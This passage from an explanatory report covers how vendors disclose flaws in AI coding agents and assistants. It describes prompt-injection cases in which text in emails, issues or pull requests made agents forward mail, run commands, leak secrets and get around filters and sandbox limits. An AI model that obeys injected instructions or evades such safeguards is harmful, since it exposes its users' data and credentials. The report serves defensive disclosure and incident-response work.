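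### What NVD's new priorities mean for readers

NVD analysts used to aim to add missing details to every CVE, which gave customers some protection against incomplete records. Since April 2026, the analysts have prioritized three groups of flaws, which Security Magazine lists as those in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, those in software that the federal government uses, and those in "critical software" as a US executive order defines it.

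Everything else still appears in the database, but with the label "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". According to NIST, submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST had also failed to clear a backlog that began in early 2024, so it moved the backlogged records published before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. It concedes that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, and it accepts emailed requests to analyse particular records.

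The change could make some scanners miss flaws. Many scanners match software against CPE strings, standardised product names that NVD analysts used to add. An expert quoted by Security Magazine warns that such a scanner may raise no alert for a critical flaw if the NVD hasn't added these strings.

Hosted assistants are barely affected, since scanners never had an installed copy to check. The risk is greater for coding tools from small companies, unless federal agencies use them or attackers have already exploited the flaw. A CNA can avoid the problem by putting the product data in the record, as Microsoft did for CVE-2025-53773, but that data may go unchecked. In the Context7 record, VulnCheck misspelled the vendor's name, an error an NVD analyst might once have caught.

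Readers also have fewer scores to compare. For EchoLeak, they could see from the NVD's 7.5 and Microsoft's 9.3 that the score depended on judgment. For a similar flaw today, they would normally see only the vendor's score, because NIST no longer routinely adds a second one. If the vendor gave no score and NIST doesn't treat the flaw as a priority, they may see none at all.

Corrections may also take longer to reach customers. NIST now reanalyses a changed record only if it knows that the change materially affects its data. If Microsoft added VS Code to the record for CVE-2025-53773, somebody might have to email NIST to get the NVD's product list updated.

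More changes are likely. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that NIST published 30 questions in August about the database's future and took comments until 13 October. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a framework that CISA announced in September for improving CVE data. In the meantime, companies that rely on AI products should follow the vendors' notices as well as the NVD. Google Cloud has a feed for its bulletins, and Microsoft publishes its notices in a machine-readable format.

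### A model advisory

The advisory below describes a flaw in Fernhill Assistant, a fictional hosted product that reads and sends email. The left column contains the whole advisory.

| Advisory | Reason for the line |
|---|---|
| CVE-1900-20417: Instructions in an email could make Fernhill Assistant forward a user's mail to an outsider | The title gives the route, the product and the harm, so nobody will confuse the flaw with the next one. The CVE Program sets aside numbers beginning CVE-1900- for examples. |
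| Affected: the hosted assistant, 3 March to 14 May 2026. The desktop app was not affected. | Dates do the job of version numbers. Since the only affected product is hosted, the CVE record needs the exclusively-hosted-service tag. |
| Cause: the assistant did not check that the user had authorised a message before sending it (CWE-862, missing authorization). | Fernhill fixed the sending step, so this weakness type is more accurate than the one for prompts. |
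| Attack: an outsider sends an email containing instructions, which may be invisible. If the user later asks about related mail, the assistant may follow them. It did so in 12 of 40 tests. | Customers learn what to look for, but attackers don't get the wording that worked. The test results help others check the score. |
| At risk: any message or attachment the user could open. The attacker could not reach other users' mailboxes. | A company can work out its worst case from the permissions of its own staff. |
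| Severity: 5.9, medium (CVSS:3.1/AV:N/AC:H/PR:N/UI:R/S:U/C:H/I:L/A:N) | The vector shows two debatable choices. Fernhill chose high complexity because most tests failed, and required interaction because the user has to ask a question. |
| Exploitation: Fernhill searched its sending logs for the whole affected period and found the attack in three accounts. It told those customers on 20 May. | The line states how Fernhill looked and how far back. Customers who heard nothing can draw some comfort from it. |
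| Fix: since 14 May, the assistant has asked the user before sending anything outside the company. Hidden instructions can still mislead the model. | Researchers can test a specific change, and customers won't assume that Fernhill has solved prompt injection. |
| Action: you do not need to do anything to fix this flaw. To check for losses, search sent mail for messages marked "via Assistant" to outside addresses between the dates above. To limit similar attacks, turn off "Read external mail". | The fix, the search for past harm and protection against future attacks are separate matters, and "no action required" would have covered only the first. |
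| History: A. Sample reported the flaw on 2 May. Fernhill published this advisory on 28 May. | The researcher's name belongs here because the CVE description can't include it. A customer who keeps logs for 90 days can still search the whole affected period on 28 May. |

Many teams would leave a flaw scored 5.9 until later, but this one could expose every contract in a mailbox. The advisory's lines on exploitation and the data at risk give them a reason to look sooner.

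The description in the CVE record can be short and still contain the main facts: "Fernhill Assistant, a hosted email service, could send mail without the user's authorisation from 3 March to 14 May 2026. Instructions in an incoming email could make it forward the user's messages to an outsider." This is more than twice as long as Microsoft's sentence about EchoLeak but takes only a few seconds to read.

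If Fernhill Assistant were an installed product, the advisory would list affected and fixed versions instead of dates, and the action line would begin with the update. Fernhill might also leave out some details of the attack at first and add them once most customers had time to update.

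## Finding and handling fixes that were never announced

Fernhill's customers could search their sent mail because Fernhill told them which dates to check. Real vendors sometimes ship a silent fix, which is a security fix with neither a CVE ID nor a public advisory. Customers may then first hear of the flaw months later, from a researcher's blog post or a news story.

### Past exposure and continuing exposure

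When a vendor silently fixes a hosted service, every customer is safe from then on, but none of them knows about the earlier exposure. Suppose that in May the maker of the email assistant had quietly stopped it from forwarding contracts. A company whose contracts leaked in April wouldn't know to warn its supplier. If one of the stolen emails contained a password, the thief could keep using it, because fixing the assistant doesn't change the password.

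Users of an installed product stay vulnerable until they update. Developers often "pin" a tool, which means telling the build system to use one exact version so that an update can't break anything or bring in tampered code. They need some way to learn that their pinned version has become dangerous, and they can't learn that from a release note that mentions only "improvements".

### Comment and Control

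GitHub Actions is a service that runs automated jobs when something happens in a code repository. A project can use it to have an AI agent review each pull request (a proposed change to the code) or sort new issues. The job often holds secrets, such as the API key for the AI model and a token for posting to GitHub. On a public project, strangers can write the text that the agent reads. Microsoft (2026) describes the same pattern across several vendors' agents, where untrusted text goes into a prompt and the agent acts on the model's output with access to secrets and powerful tools.

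In October 2025 the security researcher Aonan Guan reported a flaw in Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's tool for finding vulnerabilities in pull requests. Instructions in a pull request's title could make the agent run commands. According to *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), Anthropic asked whether the same method could steal credentials, and Guan showed that it could. The agent included the stolen secrets in its review, where the attacker could read them.

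Guan then tested other agents with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Similar attacks worked on Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Guan published the findings on 15 April 2026 under the name "Comment and Control", a pun on the "command and control" servers that attackers normally use to direct hijacked machines. These attacks did not need such a server because the instructions and the stolen secrets both passed through GitHub.

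Copilot Agent was the hardest of the three to attack. GitHub had tried to keep secrets away from the agent's commands, scan its output for credentials and restrict its network connections. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes an attack that got past all three safeguards. The attack also required a person to assign the attacker's issue to Copilot, but the page they saw didn't show the malicious part.

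The other two agents could start automatically when the attacker opened a pull request or an issue, so an analyst would have a stronger case for scoring such an attack as "no user interaction" than Microsoft had with EchoLeak.

Some projects that used these agents weren't exposed, because GitHub by default withholds secrets from jobs started by a pull request from a fork (an outsider's copy of the repository). But some projects override this protection, and it doesn't cover jobs that start when someone opens an issue.

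| Agent | Bounty | Vendor's response | Later public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Rated the flaw 9.4 (critical), blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation | None apparent |
| Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Accepted the report | Advisory and CVE record for related flaws |
| Copilot Agent | $500 | Called it a known limitation of the design | None apparent |

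No vendor had issued a CVE ID or an advisory when Guan published, and none answered Lyons's questions. The vendors' explanations come mainly from their replies to Guan.

Anthropic told Guan that its action, *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, was "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The documentation now advises users to run it only on trusted pull requests, and to require a maintainer's approval before it runs on an outsider's. This is good advice, but Anthropic added it in response to the report, so it isn't evidence that earlier users had accepted the risk. Users who had already installed the action also had little reason to read the documentation again. Anthropic itself rated the flaw 9.4, which makes it hard to argue that it had no security impact.

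The fix was weak because, as Guan pointed out, an attacker could get the same secrets with a different command. The approval setting offered much better protection, but customers had to change it themselves, and they would have learned this from an advisory.

An advisory would also have had to identify the affected versions in an unusual way, because Anthropic published no numbered releases of the action. Its suggested setup takes the latest code from the project's main branch, so people who copied it received the change automatically, but those who had pinned the action to an earlier commit (a saved state of the code) did not. Guan told Lyons that some users were certainly pinned to a vulnerable version, though he did not say how many.

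GitHub first closed the Copilot report, saying that the problem was known and that it couldn't reproduce it. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's own code that GitHub had built a filter to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid him in March, but in its final reply it said only that it was "actively exploring ways" to restrict access further. GitHub may therefore have left the flaw partly open, which is worse for customers than a silent fix.

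### Google's later advisory

Nine days after Guan's post, Google published an advisory for Gemini CLI and the GitHub action that runs it. GitHub Advisory Database's *Gemini CLI* (2026) describes two flaws. In automated jobs, Gemini CLI trusted the project folder without asking, so a malicious settings file could run code. When set to approve actions automatically, it also ignored detailed limits on which commands the agent could run, so a prompt injection could run any command.

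Google credited researchers from Novee Security and Pillar Security, but not Guan's team. It's unclear whether the update also stops Guan's attack, which got the agent to post its own key in a public comment. Stricter limits on commands might not prevent that.

The CVE record followed on 24 June, two months after the advisory. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) describes only the settings file flaw. The failure to enforce command limits looks independently fixable, since making Gemini CLI ask before trusting a folder wouldn't fix it. Under rule 4.2.11, that failure should probably have had a second ID. A reader has to follow the record's link to Google's advisory to learn that prompt injection was involved.

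Google scored the flaw 10.0 under CVSS 4.0, and the April advisory gives 10.0 under version 3.1. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) lists 7.8 under version 3, so the gap comes from rating the CVSS metrics differently, not from the change of version.

### Novee's findings

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee presented attacks on coding agents that three vendors were running in their own GitHub repositories. According to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, the vendors shipped similar default settings to customers, who could therefore have had the same weaknesses.

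Two of the three vendors' products have CVE records connected with this research.

| | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|
| CVE ID | CVE-2026-54316 | CVE-2026-12537 |
| Assigned by | GitHub | Google Cloud |
| First public notice | 17 June 2026 | 24 April 2026 |
| CVE record published | 23 June 2026 | 24 June 2026 |
| Fixed version | 2.1.163 | 0.39.1 (0.1.22 for the GitHub action) |
| CVSS 4.0 score | 6.0, medium | 10.0, critical |

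The date of the Claude Code notice comes from GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026).

An attendee's notes, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, describe Meged's three exchanges with Anthropic over about three months. In the first, instructions in a GitHub issue made the agent run commands and hand over every secret in the job. Anthropic removed most of the agent's access to commands. Meged then found that the agent could still read files outside the project. Anthropic replied that this was outside its threat model, the set of attacks the product is meant to resist, but that a way to steal data would be interesting. Meged found one, and Anthropic closed the route he had used to get the secrets out. In the third, he leaked data through requests to a website that Claude Code could contact without asking for permission.

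MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-54316, covers only the third route. The first two fixes don't appear to have records, although the first flaw let an outsider run commands under the default settings. Someone who relies on the register would see a medium-severity data leak and miss the earlier, more serious flaw.

In the second round, Anthropic treated the ability to read files as a design choice until Meged demonstrated that it could be used to steal secrets. That is consistent with the CVE definition, which requires harm, but if a researcher had stopped at the first reply, the flaw would have stayed in place with no record of it.

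Anthropic's advisory for the third flaw, which Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50594* reproduces, gives the company's usual advice about updating and thanks Novee.

The Gemini CVE record credits Meged, but its description doesn't match the attack in the notes on his talk. He used a GitHub issue rather than a settings file, and got past the limits on what the agent could run. His attack is closer to the flaw that Google's advisory includes but the CVE record leaves out. According to the notes, Google later redesigned Gemini CLI's rules for what to trust.

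The third attack targeted OpenAI's Codex and appears to have no CVE ID. OpenAI used one Codex agent to sort incoming issues and a second, with more access, to label them. The first agent could leave instructions in a shared folder, and the second would follow them. OpenAI separated the two jobs and made the workspace read-only.

The lack of an ID is partly defensible, because OpenAI set up the two-step job for its own repository and customers had no copy to update. But OpenAI also added the instruction file to a list of protected files. If that list is part of the Codex program that customers install, OpenAI's policy of assigning IDs to flaws in distributed software would be a reason to publish a record.

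### The holes in Claude Code's sandbox

A March 2026 fix to Claude Code shows more clearly what happens when a vendor doesn't announce a change to an installed product. The tool's sandbox restricts which internet addresses its commands can contact, and researchers found two ways around it.

Because of the first flaw, the sandbox allowed all outside connections under a setting meant to block them all. Anthropic released a fix on 26 November 2025, according to SecurityWeek. The flaw has an ID, CVE-2025-66479, but the record lists only the sandbox library, not Claude Code, which contains it. Guan asked for a separate Claude Code ID, and Anthropic refused because "the root cause is in the library".

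Anthropic was right to refuse a second ID, since the CVE Program's counting rules require a single ID for shared code. But the existing record could have listed Claude Code as an affected product. Without that, people who use Claude Code but have never heard of the library won't find the flaw.

The second flaw has no ID. If the user had approved a whole family of addresses, such as everything ending in google.com, a malformed address could make the sandbox allow a connection it should have blocked. A hidden instruction could then make Claude Code send private data to any server. Anthropic told Lyons (*Even Claude agrees*, 2026) that it had found the flaw itself and fixed it in version 2.1.88 on 31 March. Guan reported the flaw three days later, and Anthropic closed his report as a duplicate.

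Guan accepts that timeline but objects that there was no advisory, CVE ID or changelog entry. He estimates that users were exposed for five and a half months and gives 2.1.90 as the first safe version. Without an advisory to settle the difference, it is safer to treat every version before 2.1.90 as vulnerable.

This flaw should probably have received a CVE ID under the CNA Rules. The exception for imperfect detectors doesn't fit, because people expect a list of permitted addresses to work every time. The rules make no exception for flaws that a vendor finds itself, and customers who update manually needed to install the fix. Thailand's computer emergency response team published a warning, *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026), on 21 May, 51 days after the date Anthropic gives for its fix and one day after Lyons's article.

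### Reasons for silence and what it costs

A vendor may not announce a fix because customers have nothing to install. This applies to Copilot Agent, which runs on GitHub's servers, but it is a poor reason when the flaw exposes secrets. Some GitHub tokens expire when a job ends, but a stolen API key usually works until its owner replaces it. Customers therefore need to replace exposed keys quickly, even if the vendor has fixed the service.

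Anthropic and GitHub both gave a different reason, that the problem was a design limit and not a bug. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* explains that vendors find these cases hard to classify because the behaviour comes from the model and the available defences are only partial. Guan partly agrees, since an agent has to read pull requests to do its job.

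However, most of the changes vendors made after these reports were ordinary security fixes. They blocked commands, enforced limits and separated jobs with different levels of access. GitHub and Google also assigned IDs to similar flaws in June, so a flaw can be given a record even when it involves a language model. And if a vendor can't fix a design limit, customers need to know about it even more, because only they can reduce the risk.

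The best reason for not announcing a flaw is that an announcement helps attackers. This reason justifies a delay while the vendor prepares a fix and customers install it, but it is much weaker once the fix is in public code. Anthropic defended its handling of the sandbox flaw by pointing out that "anyone can view" the change. An attacker who studies such changes can work out what was wrong, but an ordinary user is unlikely to read them, so silence gives attackers an advantage over customers.

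When a flaw has no published record, customers' scanners won't flag it and their security teams have nothing to track, as The Next Web points out. In an audit, a company may be able to show that it installed every update for published flaws, but that evidence doesn't cover flaws without a record.

Evidence also disappears, because GitHub deletes job logs after 90 days by default. Anthropic changed its security review action and paid Guan in November 2025, but the public didn't learn of the flaw until mid-April. By then, a project using the default setting had lost its logs from before mid-January, so it couldn't check the period before the fix.

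When a vendor doesn't announce a fix, other vendors also get no warning. If Anthropic had published an advisory in November, Google and GitHub might have examined their own agents before Guan's team did.

Attackers did not necessarily use every silently fixed flaw. When CISA assessed the Claude Code and Gemini CLI flaws in June, it recorded no known exploitation of either. But if victims don't know to look for attacks, a lack of reports is only weak evidence that none took place.

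Guan told Lyons that a vendor can reasonably decide for or against a CVE ID, but that "the advisory is a must". This is sensible for borderline cases, where people can disagree about whether the flaw meets the CVE definition but customers still need the facts. For an installed product with a clear security hole, an advisory alone isn't enough, because many scanners depend on the CVE record.

### A procedure for customers and researchers

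Suppose a company runs an AI agent on its public repository and reads in the news that the vendor fixed a flaw in the agent some months ago. The flaw has no CVE ID.

1. **Find out which version is running.** In GitHub Actions, the job's configuration shows whether it follows the latest code or a pinned version. Check the tool inside the action as well. Google's action normally downloads the newest Gemini CLI, but a separate setting can hold it at an old version even when the action itself is current.
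2. **Look for traces of the fix.** Read the release notes, the history of the code and any changes to the documentation. Useful signs include a new confirmation step, a shorter list of permitted commands or a new warning about untrusted content. Search GitHub's advisory database too, since the Gemini CLI flaws were there for two months before the CVE record appeared. Repeat the search for libraries that the product contains.
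3. **Save the logs, then update and restrict the agent.** Copy any logs that will soon expire. Install the fixed version, require approval before the agent runs on an outsider's text, and remove any tool or secret that it doesn't need. Guan recommends listing what the agent may do, because blocking individual commands leaves too many alternatives. After Google's update, some jobs may stop working until their owner sets the permissions again. Simply marking every folder as trusted would bring back the old danger.
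4. **Replace the secrets.** Do this after securing the agent, or an attacker could steal the new ones in the same way. Don't wait for proof of theft if the agent read strangers' text while it had access to a valuable key. Include every secret that the job could reach, not just the key for the AI model.
5. **Search for past attacks.** Look at the agent's comments, its code changes and the job logs, and check whether anyone used the keys from an unfamiliar place. A clean-looking pull request proves little. Lyons reports that an attacker can change the title back afterwards and delete the agent's message. For Copilot, read the raw text of old issues, since the normal view hides the instructions.
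6. **Ask the vendor questions that need dates in the answer.** "Was there a security problem?" is easy to answer vaguely. Ask instead for the dates of the exposure and of any search for attacks. Keep the reply for auditors, along with a note of any question that the vendor didn't answer.
7. **Request a CVE ID.** First check whether an existing record already covers the flaw under a library's name. If so, ask the CNA to add the product. Otherwise send the vendor the affected versions, the harm and a public link. If it refuses, the dispute process can take the request to a CNA of last resort.

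A customer who can't identify the exact flaw can still complete the first five steps.

Researchers can prevent some of this work by asking, when they submit a report, whether the vendor will publish an advisory, who will assign the CVE ID and when both will appear. They should check the bounty programme's confidentiality terms before agreeing to them. If the vendor publishes nothing, the researcher's own post should include the affected versions or dates and what users can do, because customers may have no other source of information.

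### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. It will make some unannounced fixes unlawful, but its main duties begin on two different dates.

The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026 and cover products that were already on the market. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must warn a designated national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. It must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

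A flaw is "actively exploited" when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration doesn't count, so the Act wouldn't have required a report about Comment and Control or Novee's findings based on the research alone, even if they had come after September.

The wider disclosure duty begins on 11 December 2027 and applies whether or not the flaw has been exploited. Once a security update is available, the manufacturer must publish a description of the flaw, its impact and severity, and enough information for users to identify the affected product and fix it. The Act doesn't require the disclosure to include a CVE ID. In justified cases, the manufacturer may delay publication, but only until users have had a chance to install the update. Products placed on the market before that date in 2027 are exempt from this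 duty unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them later.

This duty should cover cases like the sandbox flaw in Claude Code, since users had to install a new version. Coverage of Anthropic's security review action is a little less certain because the action is free and open source, and the Act covers only software supplied as part of a commercial activity. But the action needs an Anthropic API key, and under the Act's introductory text, free software may count as commercial if it helps its maker earn money from other services.

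The Act covers hosted services only in part. Processing on a remote server counts as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for that software and the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it. The Act could therefore cover the vendor's servers behind an installed coding tool, but it generally doesn't cover an assistant that people use only through a website. The provider of such an assistant may come under NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of important services. NIS2 requires providers to manage risks and report incidents, but not to publish a notice for each fixed flaw.

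Whether the disclosure duty would apply to EchoLeak is unclear. Microsoft 365 Copilot also comes as an app, so its servers might count as part of a product. But the duty starts when "a security update has been made available", and Microsoft fixed EchoLeak without giving customers anything to install. A vendor could argue that the duty never began, and regulators or courts may have to decide.
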